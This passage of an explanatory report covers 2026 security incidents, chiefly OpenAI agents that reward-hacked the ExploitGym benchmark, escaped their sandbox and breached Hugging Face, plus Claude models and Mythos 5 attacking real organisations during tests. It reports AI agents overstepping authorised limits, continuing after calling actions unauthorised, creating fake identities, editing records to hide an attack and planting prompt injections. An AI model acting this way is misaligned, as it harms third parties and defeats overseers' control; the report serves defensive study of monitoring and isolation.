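PyPI no longer offers the two versions. LiteLLM's developers paused new releases and issued a clean one on 30 March from a rebuilt pipeline. Customers who used the official packaged installation were not affected, because it specified the exact version of every component and so did not install the new releases. Any user could have had the same protection by specifying exact versions and waiting a few days before accepting an update. However, waiting works only if somebody else finds the problem first, and a company that specifies exact versions must still make sure it gets urgent security updates.

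### Cathedral and Anthropic, October 2026

In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral reported that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal business systems in less than 12 hours. The agents were working under Anthropic's bug-bounty programme, which rewards outside researchers who find flaws and follow its rules. Most public details come from a draft of Cathedral's report that the *Washington Post* reviewed, and from Anthropic's response.

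The agents got in through flaws in third-party software that Anthropic used for administrative and sales work. Chowdhary (2026) notes in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that neither the vendors nor the flaws have been named. The published accounts also don't mention a particular stolen credential, so outsiders can't reconstruct the route. Yildirim (2026) reports in *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* that, according to Anthropic, Cathedral had first spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software, so the 12-hour figure may make the agents look more capable than they were.

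Cathedral's draft lists meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and messages about advanced models in Slack, a workplace chat service. Anthropic confirmed access to a limited set of sales, human resources and IT systems, including business contacts and basic account records. It said the agents had not reached customers' conversations with Claude, its source code or its model weights (the trained numbers that make up a model). The two accounts are compatible, and the companies disagree mainly about how much the access matters. Cathedral presented it as a wake-up call for every American company, while Anthropic replied that Cathedral had overstated the implications for national security.

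Cathedral and Anthropic both have an interest in the answer, because Cathedral sells AI security tools to companies and the US government, and Anthropic has to reassure customers. The most useful outside opinion comes from Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, who read the draft at the newspaper's request. According to 凤凰网's Chinese summary of the newspaper's report, *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), Stamos considered the problem significant. He said that every company struggles with outside applications connected to its systems, but that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

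Anthropic also accuses Cathedral of not fully following the programme's terms and of not disclosing everything it did inside the systems. Cathedral responds that it kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with good research practice. This does not really answer the accusation, because researchers can read very little data and still leave some of their activity out of a report. Anthropic has not published its logs, which could probably settle the matter.

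Because Anthropic invites such tests, the case counts as demonstrated rather than documented. If Cathedral did break the rules, though, some of its access went beyond what Anthropic had agreed to. Anthropic said that its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. That wording suggests that the rest went unnoticed. Anthropic found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws, and it disabled the affected software until the vendors had repaired it. The agents could have reached less, however they got in, if sensitive discussions had been kept out of any system that a sales or recruitment tool can open.

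### Malicious add-ons on ClawHub

Individual users take on the same risk when they install add-ons for an agent. OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that people run on their own computers, and ClawHub is its marketplace for add-ons, called skills. The security vendor Lakera says that a skill's code runs with all the permissions of the system where OpenClaw is installed. A malicious skill can therefore reach any passwords and tokens that the assistant can.

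In early 2026 the security firm Koi examined 2,857 skills and found that 341 of them, or 12%, were malicious (The Hacker News, 2026). Of these, 335 belonged to one campaign. They told users to install another program first, which was malware that steals passwords from Apple computers. Without this campaign, the count falls to 6 out of 2,522, or about 0.2%. Publishing a skill cost almost nothing, so the 12% mostly reflects how many copies one group uploaded.

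Other counts measure other things:

- ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) gives more than 230 malicious skills for the six days from 27 January. It includes skills found on GitHub as well as on ClawHub, and probably overlaps with Koi's count.
- Snyk found that 283 of 3,984 skills exposed passwords or keys to the language model, according to a blog post by Digital Applied. This was careless design and not necessarily malice, so adding these to Koi's 341 would make no sense.
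- Unit 42, the research group of a security vendor, found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked between February and May 2026, after the marketplace had begun to scan skills automatically. Five is a small number, but it covers only what Unit 42 managed to recognise.

None of these totals measures how many people installed a malicious skill or lost a password to one. Estimating that would require the number of installations of each skill and the share of users who followed the instructions to install the extra program. ClawHub's scanning should catch copies of known malware, but it will do less about a skill that only tells the user to download something harmful from elsewhere.

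Malicious software on public registries can come from AI models as well as criminals. Government Technology reports that a Claude model under test uploaded some, and that fifteen systems downloaded it. Individual users can protect themselves more dependably by running the assistant under a separate account that holds no valuable passwords than by trusting a marketplace's checks, though a fake installer can still ask for the main account's password.

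### Narrow and short-lived tokens

In most of these cases the thieves gained so much because a single credential opened a lot and kept working for a long time. Take the furniture importer again, whose assistant had a permanent token for the whole document store. Suppose the store holds 60,000 files in 40 equal folders, and a thief can copy 10,000 files an hour. The number of files the thief gets is

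min(F, r × t)

where F is the number of files the token opens, r the copying speed and t the time for which the token still works. Suppose too that nobody notices for twelve days, as with Drift.

| Token | Thief starts at once | Thief starts the next day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permanent, whole store | 60,000 files | 60,000 files |
| Permanent, one folder | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| One hour, whole store | Up to 10,000 | 0 |
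| One hour, one folder | Up to 1,500 | 0 |

The narrow scope provides most of the protection against a fast thief. The thief needs only nine minutes to copy one folder, so a one-hour limit will often come too late to save it. Expiry helps most when the thief doesn't use the token right away, for instance because they have to sell it first or find it in an old settings file. It also protects files that the importer adds later. However, the right folder changes with each request, so to use narrow tokens the importer would need a service that issues one for each task.

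The table is based on the assumption that the thief has only the token. A token that expires every hour has to be renewed, and a thief who controls the renewal can also get a new one every hour. In the Drift case, the attackers stole refresh tokens as well as access tokens, according to The Hacker News. Hourly expiry would then have meant up to 288 renewals in twelve days, which a program can easily make. Some services replace the refresh token at each use and raise an alarm if anyone presents an old one. This can expose a thief who has copied the token to another computer, because the thief and the owner will eventually present the same one.

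Renewing tokens frequently does not help if the attacker still controls the machine that renews them. The attacker can read each new token from memory, and the renewals look normal to the service because they come from the same machine on schedule. Storing the renewal key in a security chip prevents the attacker from copying it, but the attacker can still use it on that machine. Narrow token scope limits the attacker only if the machine is not allowed to request wider access. If the importer's assistant can request access to any folder, an attacker who controls it can request all forty in turn.

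The malware in LiteLLM left a backdoor, so a company that replaced its keys before removing the malware could have exposed the new keys to the attackers. It had to disconnect and clean the infected machine first, then replace the keys from a different machine.

Halting Problems' *LiteLLM Python SDK PyPI Hijacking & Cascading Trust Failure*, a secondary account, describes LiteLLM's stolen publishing credential as a long-lived token. PyPI also offers credentials that last only minutes, which the pipeline requests when it is ready to publish. A copy of one of these would soon have expired, so the attackers could not have used it later. But they were inside the pipeline through the Trivy scanner, and might have requested a new credential themselves if the scanner ran in a job with permission to publish. Running the scanner in a separate job without that permission would have prevented this. LiteLLM's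 *Security Update* (2026) describes changes of this kind, with isolated environments and a clearer separation of the release step.

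## The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and copied credentials, source code and the answers to a hacking test. The agents ran on OpenAI's models, and OpenAI was giving them that test at the time. OpenAI has confirmed its responsibility for the break-in, but only outsiders' inferences connect it to the RubyGems flood two months earlier.

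Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an attack by "an autonomous AI agent system" whose owner the company did not yet know. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) identified the agents as its own. Hugging Face published a technical timeline on 27 July, which Schneier (2026) quotes at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI published a full technical report on 26 August.

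OpenAI's and Hugging Face's accounts are not fully independent, because OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's timeline. The best outside check comes from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations that read the agents' transcripts. They were not paid but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which METR (2026) values at about $400,000. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, and Redwood Research notes that OpenAI's own investigation was outside their scope. They are therefore a better source on what the agents did than on what OpenAI's staff knew beforehand. The security vendor HiddenLayer also analysed more than 500 files that the agents left in public repositories.

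### A test with unsolved tasks

The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a software flaw to retrieve a secret string, called a flag. OpenAI ran it with reduced safeguards to measure the most its models could do. An internal research model carried out most of the intrusion. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and never meant to release it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could use with the normal safeguards, also took part.

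No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the tasks, and some may be impossible. These make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one:

(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

Agents that got stuck looked online for answers and inferred that Hugging Face might host the answers. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning the reward for a task without doing it as its designers intended. OpenAI found that the research model had learned related habits in training, where it was sometimes rewarded for probing the systems around it.

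The break-in did not improve the agents' scores. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of them had already obtained the right flag by cheating. But some had read the benchmark's paper and code and concluded that the grader would also check how they had found the flag, so they kept attacking Hugging Face to get solutions that would pass this check. OpenAI's version of the grader did not include it.

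Some agents recognised that they were doing something they weren't allowed to do. One described the attack in its reasoning as "arguably unauthorized" and continued. Another paused because of the same doubt, then resumed when a different agent told it to go ahead. Others refused to take part, but a few refusals could not stop the rest of the roughly 1,200 agents that Redwood Research counts, all of which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated.

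### From exposed credentials to administrator access

The agents escaped the test environment by exploiting zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) in an internal package server that had its own internet connection.

On 9 July they took over a program that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open without a login, and they used it as a base. Modal says its own platform stayed secure. Hugging Face and OpenAI differ on when the takeover happened. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, cites Hugging Face's time of 04:01 UTC for the first command run with full control of an outside machine. OpenAI dates the first such control of the Modal program to 11:34. Neither of the two companies has explained the gap, though they worked partly from different logs.

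The next day an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' access tokens in a public dataset. All of them allowed uploads, but they were ordinary user credentials and gave no access to the company's internal systems. Revoking them earlier would have slowed the agents but probably not stopped them, since anyone with an account can upload a dataset.

Hugging Face runs programs called workers that automatically open uploaded datasets. At 04:35 UTC on 11 July, an agent uploaded a dataset whose settings pointed to the worker's own files. Three minutes later, a worker opened those files and returned their contents, which included credentials for Hugging Face's production systems. At 16:07, the agents used a second flaw to make a worker run text from a dataset's settings as a command. According to OpenAI, 41 workers eventually ran the agents' code.

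This resembles prompt injection, but the flaws were in conventional code, so Hugging Face could close both paths completely.

The workers held more credentials than they needed to open files, and they could request temporary ones from the cloud provider. The agents used these credentials to move to other machines, where they collected more credentials for databases, cloud accounts, code repositories, the staff chat service and the company's private network. They also found dozens of API keys for other companies' services.

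The agents made their largest single gain through a configuration mistake. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary by the IT company noze, describes a connector that several internal clusters shared. Hugging Face had accidentally given the connector's account unrestricted rights. At 22:43 UTC on 11 July, about six and a half hours after running their first command on a worker, the agents used its credential to gain administrator access to those clusters.

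OpenAI says the agents went from one worker to administrative access on several clusters in under 13 hours. The two figures are compatible if OpenAI counts until early on 12 July, when the agents began to change things on other clusters. OpenAI says they only took an inventory at first.

The agents downloaded four private code repositories and a 731-megabyte benchmark file. They also copied some private data into public datasets, partly in encrypted form. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed no customer content except five datasets, which appeared to contain challenges and solutions from ExploitGym and a related test. On 13 July the agents proposed a change to the company's source code to trigger its automated build system, but the change never reached a release. If it had, the intrusion could have become a supply chain attack on Hugging Face's users.

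| Date (UTC) | Recovered actions | Main activity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 July | 3,779 | Escape from the test and takeover of an outside base |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Reconnaissance and discovery of exposed credentials |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Entry into Hugging Face and first administrator access |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Movement through the internal network and into code repositories |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Copying of data, clean-up and loss of access |

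These daily figures, which noze takes from Hugging Face's timeline, add up to 17,613 actions. The real number is probably higher, because the total includes only actions that investigators could recover, mostly from the agents' own logs on the outside base. The agents spent about two and a half of the four and a half days inside Hugging Face.

On 11 July the agents averaged one recorded action every 11 seconds for the whole day. An experienced intruder could work that fast for a few minutes, but not for 24 hours. Hugging Face found that most of the agents' actions achieved nothing, and a team of people would be reluctant to spend so much effort on attempts that mostly fail.

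### Signals that nobody acted on

OpenAI had several warnings before the agents reached Hugging Face.

| Date | Signal | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent with forbidden internet access | The wider implications went unrecognised |
| 27 June | An OpenAI alert reported a scan of its internal network | Staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the run need not stop |
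| 4–5 July | The package server failed, and an alert followed | OpenAI found the server compromised, rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Several of Hugging Face's security tools reported activity | Staff did not connect the signals at first, and cut off access on 13 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
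| 19 July | An OpenAI alert reported unusual use of credentials | OpenAI began stopping the tests five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | The two companies connected their investigations |

The connection was made almost by accident. According to Willison's (2026) reconstruction in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials OpenAI had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced them because of the attack.

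OpenAI could have intervened after the 27 June alert, two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face. The on-call staff correctly identified the source of the network scan, but that may have reassured them, because a scan looks less alarming when it comes from a program designed to carry out attacks. OpenAI has not published their reasoning.

By 5 July responders had much stronger evidence. They had found an unauthorised user on the package server and signs that someone had gained administrator control. They took the server offline, revoked credentials, blocked the known route and reported the flaw to the manufacturer. These steps suited a compromised server, but they did not change the agents' incentive. OpenAI ran models on the same benchmark again on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet by 00:06 UTC the next day. Stopping the run on 27 June would not have changed that incentive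 either if OpenAI had later restarted it under similar conditions.

OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the July response did not know how significant the agents' earlier behaviour was. It has since defined more clearly which signs of misbehaviour staff must report, and who can stop a run. This should help, because an engineer who sees only an outage has little reason to suspect the models are looking for another way out.

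The response was also slow. The 19 July alert came at 12:03 UTC, just after five on a Sunday morning in California, and OpenAI didn't begin stopping the tests until 17:37. By then the agents had read 956 secrets from one of its credential stores and gained full control of a server. Under OpenAI's new rule, responders to the most severe alerts must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If this alert had been in that category and someone had answered it at once, the tests would have paused about two hours before the agents read the secrets.

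Much of the attack on Hugging Face also happened on a weekend. On 11 July, about eleven and a half hours passed between the first leak of production credentials and the agents' first command on a worker. Someone who saw the leak promptly could have revoked those credentials and closed the flaw before the intrusion spread. Hugging Face now pages a responder within minutes of a severe signal, any day of the week.

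But paging works only if the system classifies a signal as severe. In its first disclosure, Hugging Face credited AI tools with correlating the signals and finding the attack. According to noze's summary of the later timeline, however, several tools detected something, but nobody raised the severity or connected the signals during the attack. Both accounts can be true if the tools correlated the signals only afterwards.

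A simple calculation shows why correlation is so useful. Suppose a company has 1,000 machines and three kinds of sensor, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm on any machine in any hour. One kind of sensor alone would produce

1,000 × 24 × 0.01 = 240 false alarms a day

and nobody can get out of bed for all of them. If the sensors' errors are independent, all three would go off together on the same machine in the same hour only about once in six weeks. The company could page someone for every such coincidence. It would miss attacks that trigger only one or two sensors, so it would still have to review the other alarms more slowly.

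OpenAI also says that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. No such monitor was running on these tests. The claim is plausible, since many agents openly described what they were doing. However, OpenAI made its monitors better at detecting this kind of behaviour after studying the incident, so the result is weaker evidence of how they would handle a new kind.

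### Why hosted models refused the forensic work

After the attack, Hugging Face wanted to use language models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, reconstruct their order and identify every stolen credential. It first tried leading models through commercial APIs, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. According to noze, these models were Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

The requests contained large amounts of real attack code. An investigator who asks what a malicious program does sends much the same text as an attacker who wants to improve it. The investigator can explain that the company is a victim, but an attacker can write that too, and the model cannot check. A provider that accepted this explanation from anyone would make its safeguards easy to bypass.

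Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run). It ran the model on its own servers, so no outside provider could block its requests. The logs contained stolen credentials, some of which might still work, and this setup meant Hugging Face did not have to send them to another company.

The company says the models did in hours what would usually take days. The models also made the work more complete. The agents had scrambled much of the stolen data, and noze reports that a plain search of the logs recovered only 25% of the secrets. A company that relied on that search could have left three-quarters of the stolen credentials working, unless it replaced all its credentials as a precaution. Hugging Face also began replacing credentials more broadly.

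Willison (2026) calls the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models is hurting efforts to secure software. Hugging Face similarly complained in July that its investigators had to follow a usage policy but the attacker did not. OpenAI had itself reduced the model's safeguards for a test, though Hugging Face suspected at the time that the model was either a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one.

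The case is therefore good evidence that safeguards can obstruct defenders but weak evidence that they fail to obstruct outside attackers. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) also points out that the case does not show that releasing more models openly would have prevented the intrusion. Hugging Face recommends keeping safeguards on hosted models and having a self-hosted model ready as a fallback.

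Providers can also approve defenders in advance. OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to its programme for trusted security users after the incident. Such access may give investigators a stronger model than they could run themselves, but they still have to send sensitive logs outside the company. Applying during an attack may be too late.

A self-hosted model also needs preparation. Hugging Face already had suitable computers and expertise, which many smaller companies lack. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advises security teams to test their chosen model on real malicious files before they need it. A company that can't afford the hardware could arrange to rent it, if it settles beforehand who may see the data.

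### A new kind of attacker, or familiar weaknesses

Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) presents the intrusion as a shift from AI-assisted hacking to AI-led operations. OpenAI calls it the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation. If OpenAI's agents also carried out the RubyGems attack in May, that attack came first, though the Hugging Face intrusion went much deeper.

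Much of the evidence supports this reading. No person chose Hugging Face as a target or directed the individual steps. The agents found previously unknown flaws in software that many companies use, which usually takes skilled people a lot of time. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) reports that the release notes for one update to the package server credit OpenAI staff with finding eight vulnerabilities.

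In extracts from its timeline, which skybrian posted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, Hugging Face writes that "the individual weaknesses were familiar". It lists unsafe processing of datasets, exposed cloud credentials, overly broad access and credentials that lasted too long. It says a capable human attacker could have found and used the same flaws. SANS Internet Storm Center likewise calls the techniques mundane and says only the autonomy was new.

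SANS also advised readers to treat OpenAI's first account partly as marketing, because a story about a dangerously capable model advertises the model. That was sensible in July, when little else had been published, but it is harder to defend now that Hugging Face has published its own reconstruction and outside researchers have read the transcripts. OpenAI's account also includes embarrassing details that marketing rarely does, such as the decision to let the run continue on 27 June.

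Another vendor, Elastic, says that its existing detection rules cover the types of behaviour seen in the attack. Elastic sells those rules, but the claim is believable, since Hugging Face's own tools also produced signals. Hugging Face lacked a way to pick out the important signals while thousands of failed attempts generated more, and a rule that correctly detects one step doesn't solve that problem.

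The two readings conflict less than they seem to. The agents' skill at finding flaws and their persistence were new, at least on this scale, but most of the weaknesses that let them spread were old. A company can still deal with a credential that has too many rights by removing it, but it needs to do so sooner, because an attacker that can try thousands of paths is more likely to find it.

One successful campaign cannot establish Willison's conclusion that the best models, without added safeguards, will find an exploit if one exists. The agents had a great deal of computing power and several days, and nobody has published a count of the companies that similar agents tried and failed to break into.

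The legal position is more clearly new. Schneier asks why prosecutors have not charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. He compares the case to the Morris worm of 1988, an experimental program that spread far beyond its author's control. But Morris released the worm himself, whereas OpenAI tried to confine its agents. The law's main offences require intent, and prosecutors would have trouble showing that anyone at OpenAI intended the agents to enter Hugging Face.

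### Isolation and independent controls

The most direct defence for Hugging Face would have been to isolate the workers. A program that opens strangers' files should run on a temporary machine with no production credentials and no route to the internal network. A separate program can copy in one dataset and collect the result. The agents could still have taken over such a worker but would have found little except their own file. Isolation costs more and makes previews slower, which is probably why companies don't always use it.

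Hugging Face closed the two flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and tightened the rules for what can run on its clusters. According to noze, it also stopped workers from requesting the cloud provider's credentials. That change would have limited the damage even from an undiscovered flaw.

OpenAI had a comparable problem with its test environment. It blocked direct internet access, but the package server had a connection of its own, so a flaw in one program could bypass the block. Its report now recommends several overlapping controls that do not depend on one another. Suppose each of three controls fails against one attack in ten. If the failures are independent, all three fail together only one time in a thousand. If there is also a 2% chance that some shared fault disables all three at once, the combined failure rate becomes

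0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1³ ≈ 0.021

or about 21 times higher. Adding a fourth control that relies on the same server would hardly change this. OpenAI has introduced two separate layers of network isolation, one around each test and one around the whole cluster, and it runs high-risk code inside virtual machines. The calculation still flatters the defender somewhat, because a persistent attacker searches for the one case in which a control fails, and agents that share what they find can then use it repeatedly.

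Better-behaved models would help, but they can't replace these controls. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that the instructions and surrounding software it uses in ChatGPT could make its models more than 100 times less likely to attack outside systems during ExploitGym. Suppose this reduced the chance for each agent from 10% to 0.1%. With 1,200 agents acting independently, the chance that at least one would still try is

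1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 70%

The real agents influenced one another, so the risk could be higher or lower. Either way, OpenAI needs barriers that hold when an agent tries to get past them.

Those barriers can also weaken after someone has built and checked them. One wrong setting gave Hugging Face's shared connector administrator rights, and because nothing stopped working, nobody had a reason to look at it. OpenAI now plans to have its own models regularly attack its research environments to find such mistakes, and it will have to confine those models at least as carefully as the ones that escaped.

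## Other intrusions by models under test

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking tests for similar incidents. By the next day it had found three. In each, a Claude model had reached the internet from a test that should have been sealed off, then broken into a real organisation's systems. Anthropic described what the models did in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July.

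### Searching old logs

Reviewing old logs can reveal attacks that nobody noticed at the time. Anthropic was at first able to reach only two of the three organisations. Neither of those two had detected the intrusion, so they would probably never have published an incident report.

A review also has a known denominator, which incident reports lack. Anthropic searched 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude had broken into a real organisation:

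141,006 / 6 ≈ 23,500

or about one run in 23,500. This rate does not carry over to ordinary use. The tests instructed Claude to attack something, and they ran without the filters that normally block hacking. Four of the six runs also came from a single faulty exercise, so the rate depends heavily on how many such exercises the logs happened to contain. But ordinary use isn't safer in every respect, because an agent at work often has internet access and real credentials on purpose.

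In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a set that its first search had missed. The set contained a fourth incident, from January, which brought the total to seven runs. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

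Dividing the seven runs by the new total would give a rate of about one in 69 million, although the models had not behaved differently. The wider search is more useful as a check on the first one. It found all four known incidents again, which is encouraging, but a search that misses half of all incidents would still find all four one time in sixteen.

### How the models got in

All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises from Irregular, an outside company that builds tests for Anthropic. In these exercises, an agent has to break into a machine to retrieve a flag like ExploitGym's. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. This was wrong, because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the network. The prompts also set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag.

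Claude Opus 4.7 had to find a user's name in the chat application of a fictional company that shared its name with a real website. In four runs, the model failed to get the user's name from its intended target, found the real company online and attacked that instead. It took credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model took about 1,800 actions against the intended target before switching to the real company. It then downloaded every user's email address, read chat histories and deleted a user's account.

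Claude Mythos 5, a more capable model, carried out a supply chain attack. It found a document telling the fictional company's developers to install a Python package that did not exist, so it decided to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI. Registering there required an email address, and most email providers required a phone number. The model tried and failed to get money for a phone number, but eventually found a free email provider that did not require one.

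The package was online for just under an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it, and in that time it ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security firms that install new packages to check for malware. One firm's scanner exposed its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to enter the firm's live database. A scanner that runs untrusted code needs the same isolation as Hugging Face's dataset workers, with no credentials that give access to other systems.

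The third incident involved a research model that Anthropic had built for internal use. The exercise's target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours, while the model was still working. The model then looked for the flag elsewhere, scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's web application. It used SQL injection and credentials that it found on an exposed debugging page.

In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abort the task, but the command failed because of another configuration mistake. The model tried to give up seven more times. Between these attempts, it found an outside organisation's machine, took a password from a file there and gained administrator access. It also read one person's private information.

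These intrusions required little skill. OpenAI's agents had needed zero-days to escape their test environment, but Claude had an open connection. According to Anthropic, Claude got into real companies through weak passwords and endpoints (addresses where a program accepts requests) that required no login, and it found no complex vulnerabilities. The companies could therefore have kept it out with ordinary precautions. Their failure to notice is a little more worrying, because a criminal using the same methods might also have gone undetected and would not have told them afterwards.

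### Signs that the targets were real

The models interpreted their situation in different ways.

| Model | What it concluded about its targets | How the attack ended |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.6, early version | They belonged to the exercise | It used up its allowance of text tokens |
| Opus 4.7 | They were real, but the exercise covered them | The real company's service stopped responding |
| Mythos 5 | They might be real, then that they were simulated | The session timed out |
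| Internal research model | They were simulated, then that one was real | It stopped by itself |

In July, when only the last three cases were known, Anthropic noted that the newest model had behaved best. It said this was consistent with more advanced models responding more appropriately, but warned against drawing conclusions because the three incidents were isolated and were not a controlled comparison.

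The warning was justified. Anthropic later replayed the research model's run from the point where it had recognised a real company. The model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of the replays. If every further ten actions gave it another independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have about an even chance of stopping within 120 actions:

1 − 0.945¹² ≈ 49%

If the decisions are strongly correlated, however, a model that continues once may continue indefinitely. Anthropic does not know how strongly they are correlated, but the good outcome was partly luck either way.

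Opus 4.7 is the clearest case of a model that continued knowingly. It recognised in all four runs that the system was real, but never stopped for that reason. It seems to have thought that it had permission. When the researchers asked it during replays whether it was authorised, it said yes 75% of the time. When they then asked who had authorised it, it conceded every time that its actions were not permitted.

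Further replays support this explanation. The model accessed the real company's site in about 69% of unmodified replays. When the researchers added a registration record showing that the business was real, the rate barely changed, at 67%. A notice on the site that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23%, and an instruction from the operator reduced it to zero. Opus 4.7 probably would not have accessed the company's site if the original prompt had prohibited it.

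Mythos 5's behavior is harder to explain. Early in its run, it wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, which was correct. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the run without its context, and they judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly written that the systems were real in response to only about 1% of the pieces.

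Its actions also depended little on what it said about its surroundings. When it was about to commit to the plan, stronger evidence of a real network raised the share of replays in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it took actions outside the test stayed at roughly 45%. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet reliably stopped it from uploading the package by its original route.

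### An operational failure, and what it exposed

In July Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (how reliably a model acts as its developers intend). The models had been given false information about the network, and it was arguably reasonable for them to treat it as true. Even then, this explanation fit Opus 4.7 poorly, because it had identified the systems as real and carried on.

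In September Anthropic withdrew much of the argument. It said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said. It now attributes the incidents partly to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing. Anthropic had an interest in the milder first account, which makes the correction more credible.

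The network mistake was a necessary cause of all four intrusions, since a sealed test would have prevented them. But it does not explain why the models kept attacking for hours without finding out whom they were attacking. A human tester who had to search for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number would probably have called the organisers.

Anthropic's training choices may have contributed. It trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible and one without. It released the version without them because employees found it much more usable and its alignment scores were only slightly worse. Anthropic now calls removing those exercises a mistake, though it has not found a single root cause.

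METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents. The agreement gives it access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information. The first term was eight weeks from September and could be extended. METR does not appear to have published its findings yet. METR (2026) reported at the end of August that an initial scan of its own tests had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

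### The UK AI Security Institute's test

On 4 August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed a similar case, in which agents had targeted real people during one of its hacking exercises. A false statement about the network cannot explain this case, because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker. It had also switched off the developers' filters.

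According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran the exercise 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

AISI's overall rate, about 8%, is roughly 1,900 times the rate in Anthropic's first review. Most of the gap probably comes from the test conditions. Every agent in AISI's exercise had internet access, and some prompts mistakenly led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules. AISI also counted attempts, while Anthropic counted successful break-ins. The nine Mythos 5 runs were not fully independent, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and reused its accounts.

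In the most serious run, Mythos 5 proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project and created several fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also planted prompt injections for other people's AI coding tools. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no resulting harm. Although the attempt failed, it counts as a documented attack under the definition used here because the maintainer had not agreed to take part.

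AISI discovered the activity on 28 July, three days after the unsanctioned actions began, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through the Tor network. It stopped all the runs within an hour. The human maintainer had been a more timely defence than any of AISI's technical controls. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI then started its own log review and had scanned about 40,000 past transcripts.

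In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the attack with simulated tools to find out why Mythos 5 had carried it out. Agents on long tasks periodically summarise their earlier work to save space. The researchers added evidence to one of these summaries that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that the attack was harmful and out of scope, but even with 16 it still attacked in every replay. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

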